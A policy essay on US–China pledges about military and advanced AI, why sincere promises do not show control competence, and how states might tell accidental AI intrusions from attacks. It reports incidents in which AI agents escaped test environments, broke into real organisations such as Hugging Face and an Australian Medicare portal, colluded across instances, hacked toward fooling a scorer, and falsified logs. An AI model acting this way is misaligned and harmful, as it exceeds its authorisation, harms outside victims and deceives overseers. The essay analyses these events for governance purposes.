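Even an inspector inside a command post might not be able to tell whether officers were weighing a machine's recommendations or just approving them. Ford worries that overworked officers could come to approve whatever a machine recommends. He cites press accounts of Project Maven, an American system for identifying targets, in which an operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Ford says he can't judge from outside whether such operators are careless or much better informed. In a nuclear crisis, a human official would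 have the final say either way, but the amount of thought behind the decision would differ.

The pledge is weakest once a war has begun. Ford sees some logic in letting AI direct strikes on an enemy's remaining nuclear forces after a full-scale exchange has started. This would contradict the Lima statement, but he doubts that leaders would then care much about keeping it. The threat of public punishment would no longer restrain them.

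### Shenzhen, November 2026

President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decision made by "SI" (superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI), and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview he described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

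Bessent was in a good position to know what the leaders said, since he had travelled with Trump and is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But nobody has published a text of the agreement, and VOA noted that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. During the same visit, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin did put in writing a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

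The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention military decisions.

Without a text, the understanding is less effective as a way of tying hands. American journalists and members of Congress can at least hold Bessent's words against the administration, but they have no comparable Chinese statement to hold against Xi. An official in Beijing may therefore learn slightly more about American intentions from the interview than an official in Washington learns about Chinese ones.

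The Shenzhen understanding could in principle do better than the Lima statement on the third assumption, because keeping it might require an army to give something up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. It would lose some of that speed if it had to wait for human approval. The loss would badly hurt an attacker who relies on surprise, but also a defender with missiles on the way, and it is hard to say which would give up more.

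How much a state gives up under the rule also depends on what the leaders meant. If a human must take part in "any" military decision, a warship's crew breaks the rule by setting the guns to fire automatically at incoming missiles, a form of automation that Ford says people are already comfortable with. If the rule covers only "major" actions, the crew may do this, but each government can decide for itself what is major.

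The word "involved" is just as vague. Vaddi describes a future in which a president approves a single plan of attack, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the targets without further approval. A human would have been involved, but governments would have trouble agreeing on whether this was a breach, and even more trouble detecting one.

In peacetime, an outsider would have almost nothing to inspect. During a war, analysts might notice strikes coming too quickly for anyone to have reviewed each one, or recover software from a captured drone. The accused government could still reply that a commander had approved the operation as a whole. A shared written text defining both words would not make the understanding easy to verify, but each side could at least accuse the other of breaking it.

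### Can a rival's intentions be known at all?

Some scholars think better pledges would not help much. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, argues in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (Belfer Center, 2015) that great powers can never be confident that their rivals are peaceful. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. States seldom cut their arsenals deeply, because that could leave them vulnerable. The major security institutions have had no way to penalise members that broke the rules, so joining one has proved little about a state's intentions.

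Rosato considers future intentions an even bigger problem. Leaders change their minds, or are replaced by others with different ideas. Biden, for instance, left office about two months after he made the Lima statement.

*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) contains responses by four scholars, including Kydd, to a journal article by Rosato on the same theme. Kydd's model already contained a reply to the claim that uncertainty makes reassurance impossible, because in the model a peaceful state doesn't need certainty to cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, it does better by cooperating as soon as its trust exceeds 50 per cent. Below that level, two peaceful states can begin with something small. Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's 2005 book, where he says they can do so "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

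The payoffs support him, but they also show that low trust can make the first step hard to get right. When prior trust is one third, a first step separates the two types if its stakes are between two thirds of the later stakes and twice the later stakes. When prior trust is 10 per cent, its stakes must be between 0.20 and 0.25 of the later ones. The range never disappears, but a government that trusts its rival so little would have to set the stakes with a precision that diplomacy rarely allows.

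Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for sums of about a dollar. The computer assigned each player a peaceful or hostile set of payoffs and told them the odds that their partner was peaceful. A cooperative first move was stronger evidence of peaceful intentions when the stakes were higher. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of these moves at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85 per cent at the highest. When initial trust was low, however, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at medium stakes, where the model predicted much more success. Governments may behave differently from students playing for a dollar, but they seem unlikely to find trust easier when they have far more to lose.

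Kydd's reply is less effective against the point about the future, because his model assumes that a state's type never changes. His main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose often unilateral steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist. But the Soviet Union was in decline, and Yoder argues that a rising state is much harder to believe. It may cooperate only because others are strong enough to constrain it, and those constraints weaken as it grows.

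A country that expects advanced AI to make it far more powerful is in the position of a rising state. Its restraint today may be sincere, or it may be waiting until it is stronger. A rival would have more reason to trust its intentions if it took steps that would be hard to undo ten years later, even with its greater power. Both the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding are easy to undo.

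## Why a sincere promise does not show competence

Suppose a rival irrevocably promised peaceful use, and the observer knew that the promise was sincere. In the worked example, h would fall from 0.2 to zero. That would remove the 9 units of expected harm from deliberate domination, but the other 10 of the original 19 would remain, because they come from fL, which doesn't depend on h. An observer who had less confidence in the rival's engineers and put f at 0.2 would start with an expected harm of 28 and still have 20 after the promise.

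The argument that a pledge says little about f has three premises:

1. The feared event is one that nobody in government chose.
2. A pledge can change or reveal only a government's choices.
3. A government may not know how good its country's controls are, in which case it has no private knowledge of them to share.

If all three are true, a sincere pledge should barely change a rival's estimate of f.

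The second premise holds even for pledges about control. Xi, for instance, told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A government that promises this is promising a result, but it can only choose to try. Similarly, a landlord can sincerely promise his tenants that the wiring is safe without an electrician ever having looked at it. The tenants learn that he means well, but not whether the wiring is safe.

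In Kydd's model, a peaceful state knows that it is peaceful and can reveal this. When the third premise holds, as it does for the landlord, the one making the promise has no such knowledge to reveal. The landlord does not know whether the wiring is safe, so he would make the same promise even if it were about to catch fire.

Suppose two states are peaceful and sincere, but one has good engineers and a 0.04 chance of losing control, while the other has weak engineers and a 0.16 chance. An observer who thinks it equally likely to be facing either one puts f at 0.1. Because both states want peace, suppose each would sign a pledge of peaceful use 95 per cent of the time. A signature then leaves the odds even and f at 0.1. The incompetent state may be slightly keener to sign a promise about control, because it doesn't know how much can go wrong. If competent states signed such a promise 90 per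 cent of the time and incompetent ones 95 per cent, the observer should raise f after seeing a signature, but only to about 0.102.

Backing a pledge with a greater sacrifice still doesn't show competence. Pulling forces back from a border is the same sacrifice for a peaceful state whether its engineers are good or bad.

A sincere promise may still slightly lower the estimated chance that a rival loses control of its AI, because a government that seeks domination may also rush. Suppose hostile rivals have a 0.14 chance of losing control and peaceful ones 0.09. If the chance of hostility is 0.2, the average is 0.1, and a pledge that removed all doubt about intentions would lower it to 0.09. That would take 1 unit off the 10 that come from loss of control.

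### The attack on Hugging Face

The first and third premises are empirical claims, and the events of 2026 tested them. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its production systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents and counted more than 17,000 events in its log. The company had reported the attack to the police but didn't know which AI model was behind it.

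The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to the technical report it published in August, the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them, but the agents got out.

Three investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

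The attack did not serve anyone's aims at OpenAI. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scoring program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI's version of the scoring program would have accepted, but they kept attacking because they wrongly believed they had to get round a further check.

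This supports the first premise. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, as any company in its position would, but METR read the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work and found no sign that a person had ordered the attack. No published account describes any involvement by the American government. In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, Rogoff places the incident in the context of the race between the United States and China and blames human error and hubris, "not malice".

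People at OpenAI did make choices that led to the attack, such as running the test with fewer safeguards. They knowingly took a risk, but they did not choose the attack and apparently did not know how large the risk was.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The evidence for the third premise is in the dates, which come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI made of it |
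|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | One team sees some of this, but those who later lead the response don't grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows a system failure | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, make repairs and resume testing on 7 July |
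| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A third alert | Staff investigate but see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same attack |
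| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. By then, eight weeks had passed since a team first saw agents on the internet without permission. Hugging Face had noticed within days. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned the truth when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

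Suppose the Chinese government had asked Washington on 18 July whether an American AI system had recently attacked anyone. Washington would have had to ask the companies, and OpenAI could honestly have replied that it knew of no such attack. An American assurance based on that reply would have been sincere but false.

The table relies on OpenAI's own account for most of what happened inside the company. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which did not cover how the company detected and responded to the attack. Hugging Face's announcement confirms that the victim went public first, without knowing who the attacker was. The rest is fairly believable because it is embarrassing enough to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised it as several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

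METR also found that in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records it examined, agents had falsified what the record showed for a command they ran. The cases it saw were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scoring program, not people. But METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler cases. A developer judges its controls partly by reading such records, so it could conclude in good faith that its controls had worked when they had not.

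### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers knew less about what their systems had done. The news from OpenAI led Anthropic, another American developer, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July.

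The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The test machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests. Neither company knew this. In one case, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one.

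Hugging Face had noticed the attack on it, but Anthropic had managed to reach two of its three victims and neither had noticed anything. If OpenAI had kept quiet, everyone involved might still be unaware of these intrusions.

The three cases involved three different models. The oldest continued its attack after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. A later one returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases, but they show why f is hard to know. A developer that had carefully studied the oldest model would still have had to guess how the others would behave, so even good knowledge of its controls could go out of date with the next model.

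Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's admission of a similar intrusion on 5 August. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Meta blamed an error by Irregular that had given the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* attributes the story to people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. In September, according to Willison (2026), Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular.

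Irregular's role in all three cases shows that a government may have only indirect access to the facts. An American official who wanted to know whether these tests were safe would have had to ask a developer, which would have had to ask Irregular, its contractor, and in Anthropic's case Irregular didn't know either.

These intrusions are a narrow sample. They happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack, mostly with safeguards off, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face. The damage was also far smaller than the losses L represents in the model. But The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. A rival can't work out f from this record, but can see from it that the developers had been wrong about their own controls for weeks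 or months.

### Did anyone lose control?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the usual description of the July attack is wrong. Common Dreams quotes her as saying that people who speak of "rogue" AI or "loss of human control" confuse autonomy with a badly designed reward on an assigned task. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argues that OpenAI trained agents to hack and to work together, put them in an insecure environment and failed to monitor them. Khlaaf, who has audited nuclear plants, compares the case to Chernobyl, where a reaction ran out of control and nobody thought the reactor was intelligent. She thinks the companies like to hear that their models are unstoppable because it excuses them for skipping basic engineering.

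Newport does not see a rogue agent either, since the test requires breaking into servers, and calls the real issue OpenAI's "sloppiness".

Khlaaf is right that the environment was weak and that OpenAI is responsible for it, but some of her details are less certain. She says that OpenAI set an impossible task to see what would happen, but METR says the impossible tasks were a mistake by the test's designers. OpenAI also did have some monitoring, which raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Its staff misjudged what the alerts meant, and extra sensors might not have prevented that.

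The agents also went beyond their assignment, because OpenAI had not authorised an attack on another company. METR found that the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, and joined in anyway. Khlaaf doubts that such text reliably shows what happens inside a model, but the attack was unauthorised either way.

Loss of control, in the sense that matters to a neighbouring state, doesn't require a system to have intentions of its own. The agents acted outside OpenAI's authority. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have stopped them promptly. It could have ended the test at any time, and began to do so soon after it understood the third alert. Until then it didn't know about the attack, so its ability to stop it made no difference to Hugging Face.

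Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes nearly the opposite view to Khlaaf's of what the agents are and what they may do next. Writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The argument about pledges holds whichever of them is right, because a neighbouring state needs reassurance about negligent engineers as much as about scheming machines. A Soviet promise in 1985 to use the Chernobyl reactor only for peaceful purposes would have been true, but it would not have protected the countries downwind.

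Khlaaf's objection weakens the third premise in one respect. A developer that skips precautions it knows about has private knowledge that it skipped them. If most accidents happen this way, f depends heavily on priority, and a government could learn a lot about f by questioning its companies closely. The government would still sign a pledge of peaceful use whatever the companies answered. But it might hesitate over a pledge that let outsiders check its precautions, and a rival could learn something from that hesitation.

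### Promises of effort

A government can also promise effort and money, such as funding for safety research or a rule that its companies delay a model until they have tested it. Such a pledge concerns choices, as the second premise requires, and those choices affect f. In the earlier example, full use of the best known methods lowered f from 0.1 to 0.06. For an observer who already believed the rival was peaceful, that would reduce the expected harm from 10 to 6.

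This objection shows that some promises can bear on competence. OpenAI made real sacrifices after the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity", and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. A government that bound its developers to similar steps would give a rival better grounds for reassurance than one that only declared its peaceful aims.

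But effort doesn't guarantee a result, as OpenAI's repairs in early July show. Within two days of the second alert, its staff had taken the damaged service offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were back on the internet. The staff had presumably acted in good faith, but they didn't know that agents had been sharing discoveries with one another since May. Another team at the company had seen signs of it. A foreign observer who watched only the repairs would have felt reassured on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

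A pledge of effort helps most when the developer already knows what is wrong, because a developer that has misunderstood the problem may put that effort into fixing the wrong thing.

### Is candour evidence of competence?

Another objection is that a company that can reconstruct what hundreds of agents did, and is willing to publish the result, has shown some skill as well as honesty. OpenAI told the public about the attack one day after tracing it to its own agents. Some observers praised its frankness, according to Common Dreams. But David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it."

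Both reactions are partly right, because a disclosure shows that the developer can find its mistakes and learn from them, but also that it made them. The incident also looked worse as OpenAI disclosed more. The announcement of 21 July described a breakout from a "highly isolated environment". A week later the company added that agents had got into four accounts on other services, and in August it revealed that the trouble had begun in May. A rival who read all of this should probably think better of OpenAI's honesty than before and worse of the controls it had in June. The rival's opinion of the current controls should depend on whether the repairs work.

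The speed and detail of a disclosure do help distinguish one developer from another. Anthropic found its own cases by searching for them and published them a week after the search began. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as "very brief and vague", and the statement did not name the victim. Google confirmed its intrusions about four months after they happened. An observer could reasonably use these differences to guess which company would notice the next accident soonest.

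Independent checks would strengthen such evidence. METR took no payment for its work apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledges that it kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. Khlaaf wants government audits in which the company chooses neither the auditor nor what the auditor sees, as in aviation and nuclear power.

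The objection is therefore sound, but a sincere promise still doesn't show competence. A disclosure is evidence of competence because it reports something the developer did, and a developer that had done nothing similar could not match it just by signing a statement.

The absence of a report is harder to interpret. If an official in Washington finds no comparable report from a Chinese developer, that developer may have had no incidents, hidden them, or never looked for them. Anthropic did not look for its own until 23 July, and before then its record seemed clean from outside.

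## Telling an accident from an attack

When an AI agent from abroad breaks into a state's computers, that state's government has to judge whether anybody ordered the intrusion, and the damage may look the same either way. An intrusion ordered by a foreign government is evidence about that government's intentions, and the victim may want to retaliate. If nobody ordered it, it is evidence about competence, and retaliation would punish people who were probably as surprised as the victim.

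Telling an accident from an attack was mostly a theoretical problem until September 2026, when Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, describes the news as the first sign that AI systems could cause hostile actions "without a political decision behind them".

### How the accident rate affects the judgement

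Suppose, using invented figures, that each month there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival deliberately breaks into a state's systems and the same chance that one of the rival's AI agents does so by accident. Over 1,000 months, the state can expect about 10 intrusions of each kind. If it discovers an intrusion and knows nothing else about it, there is a 50 per cent chance that it was deliberate.

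Now suppose that the rival's engineers get better at containing their agents and halve the accident rate. The state can then expect 10 deliberate intrusions and 5 accidental ones, so the chance that somebody ordered any particular intrusion is about 67 per cent. The rival's government is no more hostile than before, and the state suffers fewer intrusions. But the state has more reason to suspect each one, because a smaller share of them are accidents.

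Leaving aside the very rare month with both kinds of intrusion, the rule is:

chance that it was deliberate = deliberate rate / (deliberate rate + accident rate)

| Deliberate rate per month | Accident rate per month | Chance that an intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

When a state says an intrusion was an accident, a reputation for peaceful intentions makes the claim easier to believe, but a reputation for competence makes it harder. If a state halves both its deliberate and its accidental intrusions, its neighbours suffer half as many, but its claim that any one of them was an accident is only as believable as before.

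This matters most when the victim is close to a decision. Suppose a government retaliates whenever it thinks an intrusion is more than 60 per cent likely to be deliberate. It never retaliates at the original accident rate, but once the rival's engineers have halved that rate, it retaliates after every intrusion, including 5 accidents over 1,000 months. For a more aggressive government, which retaliates above 40 per cent, the same improvement cuts mistaken reprisals from 10 to 5. So better engineering can cause or prevent mistaken reprisals, depending on how sure the victim must be that an intrusion was deliberate before it retaliates.

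The victim also has to use its own estimate of the accident rate, which may be wrong. If a rival's accidental and deliberate intrusions each occur at a rate of 1 per cent a month, but its developers hide nine out of ten accidents, outsiders may put the accident rate at 0.1 per cent. They would then judge the next intrusion 91 per cent likely to be deliberate, when the true probability is 50 per cent.

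Chinese developers may have this problem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) also describes a case from October in which outside investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that during tests of other companies' models, some agents had browsed the web in ways it did not intend, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. That may well be true, but outsiders had found the agents first, and Tencent had no long public record of similar accidents to cite.

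American developers have such a record. Even so, Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, said of the attack on Hugging Face, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes her and also imagines someone outside any government using an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid. The victim would then have to consider a third explanation, that the rival government neither ordered the attack nor carelessly allowed it.

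### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

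The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, then created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or set up lasting access.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for nearly two months. After the Hugging Face attack, it began reviewing billions of test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded what the agent did. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.

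Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. On 15 September, staff confirmed the weakness, rated the impact as low, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles digital intelligence, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email and three months after the break-in. By then officials were worried that OpenAI might announce it first. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

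Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and, according to Channel 4 News, called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI's agents were known to have accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites.

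Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to take up with technical people. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he called this a mistake and said OpenAI would now notify victims even when it didn't fully understand what had happened. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. Kwon said this had allowed OpenAI to warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

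That is a big improvement on the 83 days between the Medicare break-in and the email. But it is one case, and OpenAI is the source for it. The company was also still looking for older cases, reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

### The same breach between rivals

An Australian official who opened the email had little reason to suspect an attack, because Australia is an ally of the United States and OpenAI had volunteered the information. If the official put the chance of an American operation against Medicare in any month at 0.01 per cent and the chance of an accident at 1 per cent, an intrusion would be 99 per cent likely to be an accident, as in the last row of the table.

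Suppose instead that a Chinese company's agent had got into an American health agency's server, and that the agency's staff had noticed the intruder on the first day. They would have seen somebody try one government health body, fail, move to another, read its configuration files and check whether it was possible to write to the server, and a spy might have taken the same steps in the same order.

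The staff might have traced the intrusion to China. The Chinese company, like OpenAI in July, might not have known at first what its agent had done. Beijing would then have denied involvement in good faith, but a guilty government would have denied it too. If the company had learned the facts in August but waited another four weeks to share them, the Americans could have suspected that it was using the time to prepare a cover story.

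Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy think tank GovAI, told Channel 4 News that if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse, each side would need a way to convince the other that "It's not us intentionally hacking your critical infrastructure". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the same programme that low trust makes such an incident more dangerous, because people would not know whether the model had gone wrong or someone had acted deliberately. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

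The three largely agree, and the arithmetic supports Xiao Qian. An ally and a rival can have the same accident rate, but the rival starts out under more suspicion. The communication channel Zilan Qian proposes would let the accused government explain itself quickly, but it wouldn't settle whether the other side should believe the explanation.

People may also order a hostile act because an AI system has misled them. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes such a case. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error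 nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and questioned the operation.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) treats this as a more realistic danger than rogue AI. Several outlets report the main facts, but all rely on CNN and its unnamed sources, so their agreement adds little evidence. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

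If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese officials would have asked whether anyone had ordered it, and the answer would have been yes. Washington would have had to explain that its special forces had seized a ship because an analyst trusted a chatbot. China might have found this hard to believe, because it regards the US military as highly capable. An analyst could make the same mistake about a cyber intrusion by asking a chatbot who was behind it and passing on the answer.

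### A stray missile and an anthrax leak

India and Pakistan have already had a dispute of this kind over a missile. On the evening of 9 March 2022, an unarmed Indian cruise missile crossed into Pakistan, flew about 124 kilometres over its territory and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Pakistan's military described the flight to reporters the next day. India had said nothing publicly, although the two armies had a hotline. On 11 March, India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to "the accidental firing of a missile".

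Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile had no warhead and no others followed, which was evidence of an accident regardless of what India said. Pakistan complained mostly about India's competence rather than its intentions. Its foreign ministry asked what safeguards India had against unauthorised launches, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had handled the missile. It wanted a joint investigation. India investigated on its own and said in August that it had dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Pakistan rejected this and again asked for a joint inquiry.

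Harmlessness would probably be weaker evidence of an accident in an AI intrusion. An attacker gains little from firing a single missile without a warhead, but a spy would want to look quietly around a government server. India's silence also suggests that a hotline is of limited use if the state that made the mistake does not use it.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The release was accidental, but the truth about it would have been as damaging to the Soviet Union as an accusation. The laboratory was part of a large secret programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined and which bans the development and production of biological weapons.

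Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, but some American scientists found the official story plausible when Soviet doctors presented it to them in 1988. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on a particular day.

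An accidental release can reveal that a state was preparing an attack. If an AI agent escaped from a secret military unit while carrying tools for disabling a rival's power stations, the government could truthfully say that it had not ordered the escape, but the rival would still learn what the government had been preparing. The accident should lower the rival's opinion of both the state's competence and its intentions, so the state would have a strong reason to hide it. States are therefore likely to use an incident channel to report accidents at commercial developers, but much less likely to report those at military laboratories.

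### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials began discussing a warning system for AI incidents in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and said afterwards that it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Kahn, 2026, *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*). Trump and Xi then approved the idea at a meeting in Washington.

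The White House wrote on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council published almost the same words the next day, but with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. Both texts also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November according to the Chinese text and by November according to the American one.

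Neither text defines an incident, which matters more than the difference in names, which is probably minor. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

Bessent said slightly more at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, the date given in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, he described a direct channel for either side to promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing models. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an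 alert.

Experts disagree about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

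The Medicare breach would have called for a warning under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's, since Australian officials rated its impact as low. A high threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies, which is an advantage when OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. But a small intrusion into a government system is hard to tell from espionage, and that is when the victim most needs an explanation. With a high threshold, staff would also have to use the channel for the first time in a crisis, having never exchanged a routine report.

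The two thresholds could work together, with technical staff reporting unauthorised intrusions and leaders hearing only about the worst. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or something similarly critical.

The governments would also need to know about incidents before they could report them. Triolo thinks each would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious ones. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, explains that no American federal law requires this, and that the White House accord signed in September creates no duty to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. China's government has more power over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies, some of them short of technical staff. Many of the country's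 best experts work at research institutes that have no right to demand a company's internal logs.

VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet operational and that senior officials still relied mainly on direct contact. At the Shenzhen summit a few days later, both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

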